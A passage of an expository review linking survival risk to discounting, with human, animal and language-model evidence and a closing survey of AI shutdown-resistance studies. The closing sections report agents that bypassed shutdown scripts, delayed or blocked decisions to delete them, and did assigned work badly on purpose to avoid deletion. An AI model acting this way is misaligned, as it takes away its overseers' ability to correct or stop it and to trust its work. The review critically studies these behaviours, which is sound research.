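The agent therefore has to violate completeness. People sometimes do this when they can't choose between two very different careers. If they were exactly indifferent, an extra $10 a year in one career would settle the matter, but it usually doesn't. Similarly, an agent that satisfies *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST) neither prefers one of two different-length trajectories to the other nor is exactly indifferent between them. This includes ⟨i, j⟩ and ⟨i, shutdown⟩, so the Third Theorem's proof doesn't apply to the agent.

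Thorstad describes tests of this idea by Cullen and colleagues (2026). Their agents collected coins in small grids and could press a button to make the game last longer. The researchers trained them with a reward designed to make them choose at random between short and long games while collecting as many coins as possible in each. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

Thorstad objects that this can make an agent much less productive. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 101, an ordinary agent would extend the game and collect 101, while an agent that chose the length at random would average 51. Cullen and colleagues would still give the second agent the highest score for usefulness, because they compare it only with the best possible result for a game of the same length. They acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. A water machine of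 this kind might let its motor seize up, since oiling the motor would only make the machine last longer.

An agent with no preference about the game's length is not necessarily obedient, since one that chooses at random still extends the game half the time. Success in small grids is also weak evidence about how a more capable agent would behave when it found a new way to prolong its life. Thorstad thinks developers need to know how serious resistance to shutdown is before judging whether such losses are worth accepting.

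### Competition from patient rivals

A company that builds short-sighted machines may lose its customers to one that builds patient ones. For example, while an impatient machine repairs wells, a rival's patient machine could spend three years on a pipeline and then take over the market. Thornley raises a similar worry in a footnote, that if developers can't make agents that are both useful and easy to shut down, some may build agents that are only useful.

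The owner of the impatient machine could plan the pipeline and reward the machine each evening for the day's digging. People have long built cathedrals this way, with labourers paid by the day. The company would have to pay for planners and inspectors, but the town would get its pipeline.

MONA's programming experiment suggests that longer-sighted training doesn't always produce the better product. The model with this ordinary training scored higher on tests it had written itself but did worse on the real task, so a customer who saw only those test scores would have bought the worse model.

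The objection is strongest when good results are easy to recognise but good plans are hard to understand. In Go, anyone can see who won, so a patient system can safely learn moves that no overseer would have approved. In a business like that, a company using MONA could fall far behind, and would have a strong reason to give it up unless its rivals had to follow the same rules.

Machines that resist shutdown could also become relatively more common without doing better work. Suppose a hundred machines accept shutdown and a hundred resist it, and owners try to switch off a tenth of each kind every year. After ten years, about 35 of the first kind and all hundred of the second remain. Owners can replace the machines they switch off but can't get rid of the ones that resist. A few patient machines could therefore remain a problem long after developers stop making them.

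## Whether people and animals discount by their chance of survival

So far we have calculated how an agent should respond to its chance of survival. People and animals face real hazards, so we can check whether they respond this way.

Yaari's model predicts how much a change in the risk of death should change discounting. Suppose a woman has no annuity and no pure time preference, and her yearly risk of death falls from 3% to 2%. Her discount rate then falls by one percentage point, so 100 units promised in thirty years are worth 55 units to her now instead of 41. Her expected remaining lifespan rises from 33 years to 50, so training that pays her a fixed amount every year for life is worth 50% more.

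The effect of a longer expected life on saving is harder to predict. Baranov and Kohler, in *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment*, point out that people who expect to reach old age have a reason to save for it, but people who expect more healthy working years may need to save less. If people who expect to live longer do save more, that isn't necessarily because they discount the future less.

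### Learning that life will be shorter or longer

Researchers can't assign lifespans at random, but the inheritance of Huntington disease comes close. The disease is a fatal brain disorder that usually appears in middle age, and each child of a parent with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it. In *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (2013), Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey compared people who had started with the same risk but differed in whether they turned out to have the disease. Those with the mutation completed less education and less job training. For each 10% reduction in life expectancy, college attendance fell by roughly 10%, although an earlier draft of the paper put the fall at about 4%.

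Chance decides who inherits the mutation, so the two groups should have had similar families and schools. But Huntington disease also damages thinking and movement, and some people may have given up studying because it had become difficult. Others may have expected to be too ill to use a degree. The result suggests that people invest less when they have fewer good years to benefit, and they would do this even if their patience hadn't changed.

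Baranov and Kohler studied a change in the other direction. Malawi began offering free HIV treatment in 2004, and it reached clinics near the villages in their survey shortly before 2008. The survey follows up to 4,000 people in 120 villages. Baranov and Kohler compared the same people before and after treatment arrived, and checked whether those living closer to a clinic changed more.

In 2006, only 20% of people had any savings. By 2010, living about six kilometres closer to treatment had raised a person's chance of having savings by 10 percentage points. Families closer to treatment also spent more on their children's education, and the children completed about 0.3 more years of school. Reported earnings and spending on clothes didn't change, so the families had not simply become richer.

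The effects were about as large among people without HIV, who had no immediate use for the treatment but came to expect longer lives. In 2006, people in the survey put their risk of dying within five years at 39% on average, while life tables gave 10% for people in their late thirties. Their belief implies a hazard of about 10% a year, compared with a true hazard of about 2%. Baranov and Kohler estimate that living six kilometres closer to treatment added six years to the lifespan people expected. For someone who began with a constant hazard of 10%, six extra years would lower the hazard to about 6% and, according to the theory, lower the discount rate by nearly four percentage points. The survey didn't measure discount rates, so we can't check that figure.

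This is better evidence that beliefs about survival affect investment than the Huntington study, because most of the people were not ill. But the survey first asked about savings in 2006, so Baranov and Kohler had to use other data to estimate whether savings were already growing faster in villages near the clinics. They found no sign of this. They also can't rule out that people saved more because they were less anxious or depressed. And the survey counted only money, so some of the new savings may be wealth that families once kept as livestock.

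In both studies, people with longer lives ahead of them spent more time preparing. Baranov and Kohler compared boys with girls, whose life expectancy rose by different amounts, and estimate that each extra year of expected life adds about 0.1 years of schooling. That leaves most of the added time for using the education, as with Hutter's agent that knew it would live for 2,700 years. But these gains are only a few years of human life, and the same proportion may not hold over centuries.

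### Patience in 76 countries

In *Life Expectancy, Age, and Patience*, Sunde, Falk and Hermle (2026) measured patience using a much larger survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries. Respondents chose between imaginary payments at different dates and rated their willingness to wait. The researchers estimated each person's remaining years of life from United Nations tables, based on age, sex and country.

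Comparing whole countries would be misleading, because people in rich countries live longer but also have better schools and banks, which could also affect patience. Sunde and colleagues therefore compared people of different ages within each country. A 50-year-old has fewer years left than a 20-year-old everywhere, but the size of that gap differs between South Africa and the United States. If life expectancy affects patience, the gap in patience between the two ages should vary across countries in the same way.

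Ten more years of life expectancy went with an increase in patience of 0.16 standard deviations, a small difference compared with how much people vary. Controlling for education, income, religion and language hardly changed the figure. Life expectancy had no clear link with trust, altruism or willingness to take risks, so people with longer lives ahead were not just giving more positive answers to every question.

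The effect may be larger than the theory predicts. An earlier draft of *Longevity and Patience* (Falk, Hermle and Sunde, 2019) put it at five percentage points on the discount factor for every ten years of life expectancy. With a constant hazard, raising a person's expected remaining life from 40 years to 50 lowers the hazard from 2.5% to 2% a year, which should raise a yearly discount factor by only about half a percentage point. If the draft's figure refers to a yearly discount factor, it is about ten times larger than the change in hazard can explain. Something else that varies with life expectancy may be adding to the effect, or people may react to danger more strongly than Yaari's model implies they should.

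Patience may also lengthen life, so a link between life expectancy and patience doesn't show that expecting to live longer makes people more patient. In 1966, researchers asked 13,000 Swedish 12- and 13-year-olds questions such as whether they would rather have 100 kronor now or 1,000 in five years. *Patience could increase longevity* (Magnusson, 2022) reports that the more patient children were less likely to die before 65. Sunde and colleagues reduce the problem of reverse causation by using death rates from older generations, which the people in the survey could not have affected. But nobody assigned these life expectancies at random, and Sunde and colleagues describe their result as a correlation.

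The pattern also reverses among people with very few years left, who are more patient than the trend predicts. Sunde and colleagues suggest that impatient people tend to die earlier, so those who survive to be very old are unusually patient. They reproduced the reversal in a simulation that gave patient people better odds of survival. This shows that the explanation could work, but not that it is correct.

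### People who were certain they would live

For *Time preference and its relationship with age, health, and survival probability* (2009), Chao, Szrek and colleagues surveyed 175 people in townships around Durban, South Africa, when AIDS was killing many young adults. Each person made nine choices between imaginary sums, such as 54 rand today or 80 rand in 30 days, and then said how sure they were that they would be alive in a year.

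The table compares the discount rates in each group with the rates that their own stated risk of death would justify.

| Stated chance of living another year | People | Average discount rate per day | Rate justified by that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or less | 36 | 6.3% | 0.14% or more |
| 70% to 80% | 48 | 2.9% | 0.06% to 0.10% |
| 90% | 24 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 100% | 67 | 4.4% | 0% |

The first three rows fit the theory, at least in direction. The last row does not, because the theory predicts that people who were certain of surviving the year would be the most patient. The pattern remained when Chao and colleagues took account of age, health, education and neighbourhood, and they call it "somewhat perplexing". Some people who answered 100% may not have been thinking carefully about the future, and might also have taken the money today without much thought.

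Discount rates followed a similar pattern for physical health and were highest among the sickest and the healthiest people. Chao and colleagues suggest that very ill people may need cash immediately for medicine or food, and that healthy people may want to enjoy their money while they still can. Neither explanation depends on the risk of dying. The sample was small, most of the people owned or had owned a small business, and no real money was at stake.

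Age made no difference to discounting in the Durban study. Many earlier studies had used age as a substitute for the risk of death, with conflicting results. Chao and colleagues describe an American study of 36 people in which the oldest were the most patient, and a British study of 123 people in which the oldest were the least patient. The larger survey by Sunde and colleagues may help explain the conflict. They found that patience fell steadily with age, but when they accounted for remaining years of life, it rose with age until about 60. Experience may therefore make people more patient as they age while the approach of death makes them less patient, and the balance between the two effects could differ between samples.

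### Too impatient for mortality to explain

In every group in Durban, people discounted far more than their risk of death could justify. On average they thought they had an 18% chance of dying within a year, which is a hazard of about 0.05% a day. At that rate, 80 rand in 30 days is worth about 79 rand today. But the median person discounted at about 2% a day, which makes the 80 rand worth only 44 today, so that person would take the 54 rand now rather than wait.

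The gap is also large in safer places. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of many experiments in which adults discounted at an average of 33% a year, although estimates varied enormously. Economists usually assume about 5% a year when they model whole economies. A thirty-year-old in Switzerland has a risk of death of about 0.04% a year, so even the 5% rate is more than a hundred times that risk.

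Some of this discounting may reflect doubt that the experimenter will pay, a need for cash or present bias. Whatever the causes, a longer life could remove only a small part of it. The finding from studies such as the one in Malawi that survival affects people's choices can still be correct, since a change in hazard can shift a discount rate even if hazard doesn't account for most of it.

### A danger to everyone

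If everyone might die at once, people have another reason to doubt that they will see the future. Growiec and Prettner use a mathematical model to examine whether this danger makes people more impatient than an equal danger to themselves alone. They didn't survey anyone about extinction or try to change anyone's beliefs.

In the model, each person has a chance m of dying in each period, and humanity has a chance M of dying out. Someone who cares only about their own life has a discount factor of

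(1 − M)(1 − m)

For this person, the two dangers are interchangeable. Someone who cares equally about every member of a family, including those not yet born, reasons differently. If births replace deaths, the family stays the same size, and only extinction can end it. The discount factor is then

1 − M

Suppose m is 1% a year and M is 0.1%. The selfish person discounts at about 1.1% a year and the family-minded one at 0.1%. If M rises by one percentage point, both discount rates rise by about one point. If m rises instead and births keep pace, only the selfish person becomes less patient. Growiec and Prettner also consider the case where what matters is the survival of a person's genes. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so births only partly make up for deaths, and the discount rate lies between the other two.

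Births protect a family's goals much as copies protect a software agent's goal, and neither helps against a danger that strikes everyone at once.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe the risk of extinction is high will become less willing to pay to prevent it, because they will care less about the future. They allow an exception if people believe that a measure would lower the risk. This exception is large, since the purpose of prevention is to lower the risk. Their model also doesn't include a choice about whether to pay for prevention.

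The paradox seems to depend on how quickly prevention works. Suppose people discount at 1% a year for reasons other than the risk of extinction, and a project would remove that risk entirely. If the project works at once, it is worth 50 years of present welfare when the risk is 1% a year and 91 years when the risk is 10%, so greater danger makes people willing to give up more for it. If it takes thirty years to work, it is worth 27 years of welfare at the lower risk and only about three at the higher one, because humanity will probably not last long enough to benefit.

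Growiec and Prettner's argument is therefore more convincing for slow research programmes than for measures that work immediately, such as halting a dangerous experiment. It would also need evidence that people respond to news about extinction in this way. People in Malawi changed their behaviour when a danger receded, but that danger was familiar, since they had been going to a median of three funerals a month. A danger that has never happened may affect people's behaviour much less.

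### Animals with more or less to lose

Animals can adjust to danger without calculating anything, because natural selection favours those that leave the most surviving offspring. An animal that will probably die soon should breed now, but one likely to live for many years can grow first. Wandering albatrosses, which can live for more than fifty years, usually start breeding at about ten.

Albatrosses differ from short-lived birds in many other ways, so a better test changes the danger within one species. In 1976 the biologist John Endler moved guppies in Trinidad from a stream where predators ate many adults to one where the main predator took mostly young fish. After eleven years, the guppies' descendants matured later and at a larger size. Reznick, Bryga and Endler reported in *Experimentally induced life-history evolution in a natural population* (1990) that the differences persisted in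 fish raised in the laboratory, so the guppies had inherited them.

A later experiment with guppies did not fit the usual theory, which predicts that animals from dangerous places will also age sooner. In *Effect of extrinsic mortality on the evolution of senescence in guppies* (2004), Reznick and colleagues found that guppies from more dangerous streams lived longer in the laboratory and went on breeding for longer, though danger had affected when they began to breed.

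Some animals also put more effort into their present brood when their own prospects worsen and there may not be another. Biologists call this *terminal investment*. Velando, Drummond and Torres tested it in *Senescent birds redouble reproductive effort when ill* (2006). They injected male blue-footed boobies, a long-lived seabird, with a substance that sets off the immune system without causing an infection. Older males responded by working harder at breeding, but younger males, who could expect more breeding seasons, did not.

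The same kind of injection had the opposite effect on female house sparrows. In *Assessing the cost of mounting an immune response* (2003), Bonneaud and colleagues found that treated mothers fed their chicks much less and raised fewer of them. A sick animal may have more reason to invest in its young but less energy to do it, which makes terminal investment hard to detect.

In 1994 the ecologist Colin Clark proposed a related idea, the *asset-protection principle*, that an animal should take fewer risks the more future reproduction it stands to lose. Nicolaus and colleagues tested this with wild great tits in *Experimental evidence for adaptive personalities in a wild passerine bird* (2012). They changed the number of chicks that parents had to raise, which altered the parents' own chances of survival. Birds whose chances had fallen then explored unfamiliar surroundings faster than birds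 whose chances had risen. Biologists treat fast exploration as a sign that a bird is willing to take risks.

That interpretation may be wrong. *Individual differences in behaviour explain variation in survival* (Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä, 2020) pooled many studies and found that animals that behaved more riskily did not die sooner overall, and in the wild they lived longer. Bold animals may be in better condition, or quick exploration may be less dangerous than it looks.

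Even if people's impatience is partly inherited, evolutionary theory doesn't clearly predict how it should change with age. Chao and colleagues describe two models. In one, by Alan Rogers, young adults discount the most because they compete to reproduce, while older people save resources for their relatives. In the other, by Sozou and Robert Seymour, old people also discount heavily, because they are unlikely to reproduce again and the model leaves out inheritance. Small changes in the assumptions reverse the prediction, so a survey that matches one model is weak evidence for it.

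### Which responses a machine might share

People in Malawi invested more when they came to expect longer lives, even if their own health had not changed. This is the most relevant finding for designed agents, because any agent that plans ahead and must survive to benefit has the same reason to invest more when it expects to last longer. Such an agent would respond to the risk it believes it faces, and it could overestimate that risk, as people in Malawi overestimated their risk of death. If a machine put its risk of shutdown at 10% a year when the true figure was 2%, it would value 100 units due in ten years at 37 instead of 82.

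Asset protection could also carry over to designed agents, because it follows from the same arithmetic. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' example, an AI assistant with no evolutionary history took fewer risks when it had a small budget and many rounds ahead of it. But a designed agent has no counterpart to the evolutionary reasons for hurrying when young and fertile or saving for relatives.

Over many generations, selection made the guppies slower to breed, and they stayed slower in a laboratory without predators. Training, like selection, keeps some behaviours and discards others. A system trained on tasks that often ended early might learn to take quick rewards, and might keep doing so even after its operators decided to run it for decades. None of these studies tested this, but it would mean that an agent's behaviour could reflect the hazards of its training more than those it now faces.

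People's strong impatience also limits what we can learn from their behaviour about very long lives. Someone who discounts at 5% a year for reasons other than the risk of death would press the water machine's button within twenty years, however safe she was. At 33% a year, she would press it in about three. A machine without that impatience might wait thousands of years, which we could not have learned from studying people.

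## What time preferences language models show

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up human impatience. Researchers test this by asking models, as they ask people, whether they would rather have a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later. They vary the sums and the delay to find where the model switches from one to the other. If a model takes $1,000 now over $1,400 in a year but would wait for $1,600, it switches at about $1,500, so a dollar in a year is worth about 67 cents to it now. Repeating this for many delays gives a discount curve. Researchers usually compare it with an exponential curve and with the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and a larger k means more impatience.

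### From very impatient to very patient

In early studies, models appeared very impatient. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) reported discount rates implying that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 would value $100 in a year at about $35 now. The figure was about $32 in languages that mark the future tense more strongly. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) offered nine models a choice between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of between a month and 50 years. Only three models passed a basic check that they preferred some money to none and discounted longer delays more, and all three discounted more steeply than people do.

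Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, offered models a choice between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbola closely fitted the choices of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. As models got larger, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential fitted worse. This trend covers only models whose answers gave a consistent curve, because the researchers left out the rest.

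Mazeika and colleagues take the trend to mean that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of a curve can't show this, because a steep hyperbola gives the future very little weight. With a k of 1 a month, a hyperbolic discounter values $1,000 in five years at $16 now, while an exponential discounter with a rate of 1% a month values it at $549. The shape doesn't identify the cause either, since a hyperbola can be a sound response to an unknown hazard, but a model could also have picked up the pattern from people.

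More recent models look patient. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues gave several models a 27-question test that psychologists use with people (*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, 2026). Claude, Gemini and the small open model Qwen3-8B each had a discount rate (k) of 0.0016 a day, and the smaller Qwen3-4B had 0.0025, compared with 0.013 for people. At these rates, $100 in 100 days is worth $86 today to Claude and $43 to a person.

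The paper summarises this as discounting 3 to 8 times less steeply than people do. The lower end seems to come from when Qwen3-4B played a patient addicted to heroin. Without that role, the discounting is 5 to 8 times less steep.

### One model, several answers

Models appeared more patient in 2026 than in 2023, but the difference may come partly from changes in the tests, which can strongly affect the results. In a second experiment, Rios-Sialer and colleagues started from the same 27 questions and adjusted the later sum until the model changed its answer, going up to 20 times the immediate sum. With this method, Qwen3-4B's median k was 0.018, about seven times its earlier value and higher than the human figure.

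When asked to reason before answering, Qwen3-4B often refused to wait for any sum offered. It took $31 today over $620 in a week. Playing a heroin patient, it took $47 today over $924 in 160 days but chose to wait for $925, even though it argued for taking the money today in both cases. Qwen3-8B made the opposite mistake in the same role. It chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had today, explaining that the delay might help with impulse control.

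*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B, with its reasoning mode on, needed less extra money to accept a longer wait than a shorter one, which fits no ordinary discount curve. Qwen3-8B needed more for the longer wait, as people do.

The sums and delays on offer can also limit what a test detects. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues asked 12 models to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that fell a cent at a time from 20 cents to 13. Any model that discounts at less than about 89% a year should prefer to wait once the sooner sum drops to 19 cents, so models with rates of 1% and 80% a year should give the same answers.

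Mazyaki and colleagues mainly studied whether instructions could change a model's patience. Only two models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini, responded properly when told to focus on the future or the present. Both became more patient when playing a finance minister and less patient when imagining a national disaster. GPT-4o's answers were scattered, and it could become less patient when told to focus on the future. This is hard to reconcile with its smooth curve in *Utility Engineering*, although averaging many answers can produce a smooth curve even if individual answers vary widely.

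DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini also gave patient answers when told to act as an AI. The study comes closest here to measuring the models' own patience, but "AI" may be another role, which a model could play by drawing on what people have written about patient machines.

Some models may be predicting what a person would choose. One DeepSeek model kept choosing the sooner payment until that payment had fallen to 14 cents. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had no use for money and had relied on "a model of common human decision-making". Models' explanations are weak evidence, since Qwen3-4B's stated reasons sometimes contradicted its choices. But the DeepSeek model's explanation is plausible, because the model had nothing to gain or lose in the test.

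The order of the options can matter more than their dates. In another of Rios-Sialer and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the later payment when it was listed second, but only 23% of the time when it was listed first. The 62% average mostly reflects a habit of picking the second option, though it could be mistaken for mild patience. Researchers often ask each question in both orders and pool the answers, as Mazeika and colleagues did. This keeps position from favouring either payment, but it makes a model that always picks the second option appear exactly indifferent between them.

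### Whether models respect a deadline

That test covered 30 models, with 960 prompts each. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a payment of $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts also gave a deadline by which the result had to count. If the deadline is one to five years away, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so a model should choose it however patient it is. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year payment.

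| Model | Deadline in 1 year | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 50 years | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% | 100% | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 47% | 53% | 100% | 100% | 96% |

Qwen3-4B favored the ten-year payment more as the deadline moved from one year to five, even though the money would still have arrived after it. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose each option about half the time at those deadlines because it nearly always picked whichever was listed first.

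The leading commercial models chose the payment that would arrive in time in 95% to 100% of cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models followed a crude rule, taking the early payment whenever the deadline was under ten years, instead of reasoning about which payment would arrive in time. Their data can't distinguish the two, because the later payment always came after exactly ten years and a model that reasoned perfectly would also switch at that point. Researchers could test this by moving the later payment to year four and checking whether the models then switched at four years.

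The smaller Claude models' choices depended on the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away. Both payments arrive by then, so the order effect suggests that the models had no firm preference between them, and it is weak evidence about whether they understood deadlines.

GPT-5.4 responded most clearly to the size of the reward. With no deadline, it chose the ten-year payment 62.5% of the time when that payment was $100,000 and every time when it was $300,000 or more. Waiting for the $100,000 makes sense for anyone who discounts at less than about 17% a year.

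### How a model represents time

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also examined the *activations* of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Across 4,588 prompts, the activations for different deadlines formed an ordered pattern from seconds to centuries. The activations also formed two clusters, one for each choice, around the point where the user's message ends and the reply begins. The model therefore has much more detailed information about time than its answers suggest.

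The researchers copied activations from one prompt into another to find out which parts of the model affect its choices. Copying had the largest effects in the middle and later layers. Activations in those layers also varied with whether a chain of calculations contained errors, so the layers aren't specific to patience.

The researchers then tried to change the model's patience by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. At the best setting, the odds of it favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one rose by a factor of 3.4, from nearly even to about four to one. When it wrote longer answers, it also focused less on urgent problems and more on strategy. Reversing the pattern had the opposite effect. The quality of the writing fell when the researchers made the pattern slightly stronger.

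This might eventually give designers another way to make an agent impatient, besides the shrinking rewards Thornley suggests. So far the evidence comes from one small model, and a change in what that model writes about long-term plans doesn't measure how much an agent would give up to avoid being switched off.

### Whether a model's own lifespan matters

None of these results shows that a model discounts because it might stop existing. The model never receives the money. If it regarded the end of the conversation as its own end and cared only about payments it could collect itself, it would refuse to wait even a day. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 usually chose the ten-year payment when there was no deadline, and no company has kept a language model in service for ten years. The prompts described people such as the head of a household or members of a committee, so the model was probably choosing on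 their behalf. An assistant that helps people plan should base its discounting on their prospects rather than its own.

Some experiments vary how soon a game will end, though not how long the model itself will last. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), Payne and Alloui-Cros had models play the prisoner's dilemma over many rounds. Two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who betray each other get 1 each. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The models were told the chance that the match would end after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75%.

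The chance that a match ends after each round works like a hazard rate. Against an opponent who never forgives a betrayal, cooperating pays off only if there is at least a 50% chance of another round, so a player should cooperate in the first two versions and betray in the third. Google's Gemini betrayed its opponents more as the expected length of the match fell, but OpenAI's model became more cooperative. The likely length of the match often came up in both models' explanations. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each version of the tournament only once, so chance may account for part of the difference.

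*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) and *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describe similar games, with either a fixed number of rounds or a chance of another round. In all of these games, the model can expect to continue existing after the game ends.

*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to testing whether lifespan affects discounting. It describes a simulated world in which language-model agents gather energy, reproduce and leave behind written objects that outlast them. The agents have limited lifespans and learn at each step how much time they have left. But they all start with the same lifespan, and the study examines their culture and cooperation, not their discounting. Comparing young agents with old ones wouldn't isolate the effect of remaining time, because old agents also have more experience and may have different amounts of energy.

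No published experiment appears to have varied how long a language model expects to exist and then measured its discounting. Researchers could do this with an agent that works on one task over many sessions. They would tell some copies that their monthly hazard of permanent shutdown is 1%, and others that it is 10%. Each copy would then choose between some computing time for its task now and a larger amount in a year. If the copies discount only by this hazard, 100 hours now should be worth as much as 113 hours in a year to those told 1%, and as much as 332 hours to those told 10%.

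Some of the offers should pay out even if the agent is gone, for example by giving the hours to a successor with the same goal. If the agent cares only about the task, the hazard shouldn't affect its choices about these offers. An agent that became as impatient about them as about offers that require it to survive would be reacting to the mention of shutdown, or copying how people behave when they expect to die. Another group could be told that an unrelated system faces the 10% hazard, which shouldn't affect their choices.

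The researchers would also need to vary the order of the options. To see whether the agent kept to its plan, they would need to offer the choice again once the year had almost passed. They shouldn't tell it to maximise its total hours, because that would only test its arithmetic. The agent should receive the hours it chooses, since it might answer an imaginary question as a person would and choose differently when its own task was at stake.

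## Whether AI agents give up their tasks to survive

An AI agent may ignore an order to shut down only to finish its job. In that case it is putting the job ahead of its own survival, unlike a machine that spends centuries making itself safer before it lays any pipe.

Evidence of that kind of deferral would have to meet two conditions. The agent must protect itself in a way that leaves its task undone or badly done. It must also do so more when it expects a longer future, because the extra years of work make early self-protection worthwhile. An agent that protected itself just as much when it was certain to be retired soon would have some other motive, or might be copying how people behave when they face death.

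Researchers could test the second condition by telling some agents that their operators will retire them next week whatever happens, and others that they will run for ten years if they survive today. No published study appears to have done this, so existing experiments mostly concern the first condition.

### Treasure behind a poison zone

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language-model agents into a grid world modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple creatures gather food. The agents use energy when they move and die if they run out, but nobody told them to stay alive.

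In one experiment, the researchers told an agent to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. In some runs, a poison zone lay across the path, and the prompt warned the agent that it would die soon after stepping in. With the poison there, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each complied in 33.3% of runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied in 83.3%. Three larger models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, always complied. Without the poison, every model always complied except GPT-4o-mini, which complied in 50% of runs.

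All these rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six runs per model in each version. A rate of 33.3% would then be two runs out of six. If the poison made no difference, a model that complied in eight of its twelve runs would show a drop from six to two about 3% of the time. Three models showed that drop, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but six runs are too few to rank the models.

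The agents that stayed back may not have been sacrificing the task. The fully compliant agents advanced about 6.7 steps north when there was poison and 13 or 14 when there wasn't, so the poison seems to have killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that foresaw this had nothing to gain by going, even if it cared only about the treasure. A better test would use a poison that killed the agent only after it delivered the treasure.

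The models may also have been playing a role. In another test, Masumori and Ikegami placed pairs of starving agents side by side with no food in reach. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in five runs out of six, but in only one out of six when the researchers added a sentence saying that it was a player in a simulation game. They take the drop as a sign that the earlier attacks came from a real survival instinct. It could equally mean that GPT-4o continues whatever story is in its prompt, which here described a creature that could kill others for their energy and included a request for its "thoughts and feelings". Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its runs with or without the extra sentence.

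### Decisions about the agent itself

*SURVIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that puts agents in ordinary jobs. It defines self-preservation as anything an agent does to block, delay or undo a decision to switch it off, replace it, restrict it or retrain it, whatever the agent's motive. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated person hands an agent a decision about itself. For example, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report faults in its own dose checks, and the report will get it switched off.

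Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, agents showed self-preservation 26.4% of the time. In 70% of those cases, the person never got what they needed. The self-preservation rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 61% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5's figure may overstate the problem, because in 43% of its cases it handed the decision back to the human. The researchers count this as delay, though they accept that it can be reasonable.

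When agents resisted, they most often cited their own fate (37% of cases), followed by the task (30%) and other people (19%). An agent's stated reason may not be its real one, so the researchers also changed the scenarios one feature at a time. When the agent faced a restricted mode instead of permanent deletion, the share of runs in which it resisted and blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. Resistance that cited the agent's own fate fell from 10% of runs to 3%, while resistance that cited the task stayed at 12%. When someone else could reliably cover the work, resistance that cited the task fell by half, while resistance that cited the agent's fate didn't change. This suggests that the stated reasons track a difference in behaviour.

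Zhang and colleagues also built pairs of scenarios that kept the decision the same and changed who or what would bear the cost.

| The agent's job | Self-preservation in one version | Self-preservation in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts to train a lie detector | 21% if the detector will monitor the agent | 7% if it will monitor another agent or a person |
| Take a knowledge test | 24% if a high score means deletion | 5% if the score changes nothing |
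| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 54% if the memory holds a clinic's only notes | 10% if it doesn't |
| List the services that should survive a cost cut | 51% if the agent doesn't qualify | 64% if an ordinary tool doesn't qualify |

The lie detector and the knowledge test come closest to meeting the first condition, since some agents did their assigned work badly on purpose when good work would count against them. The cost cut shows how easily a study can go wrong without a control. Agents broke the rules to save themselves in about half the runs, which looks like strong self-concern until we learn that they did at least as much for an ordinary tool. None of them cited their own fate. (The gap between 51% and 64% is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that agents care more about tools.)

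The effect of permanent deletion bears somewhat on the second condition, because an agent loses more of its future through deletion than through restriction. But a restricted agent also keeps running and can still do some of its work, and the researchers had to rewrite several sentences to switch between the two. They also never let an agent secure itself first and return to the task later, so their results can show an agent sacrificing its work but not deferring it.

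### Unfinished work and unclear instructions

In the best-known study of shutdown resistance, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, a notice warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. According to Thorstad's review of the study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the shutdown and carried on in 88% to 95% of runs.

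The models had a plain reason to resist shutdown, because the researchers had told them to solve the problems. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when the researchers instructed it that shutdown outranked everything else. A team at Google DeepMind then eliminated resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. Resistance did not return when the team said that a more capable system would replace the model.

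A clearer instruction was enough to change these models' behaviour, which suggests that they did not have a very strong preference for survival. They may still have had one that was weaker than their preference for following instructions.

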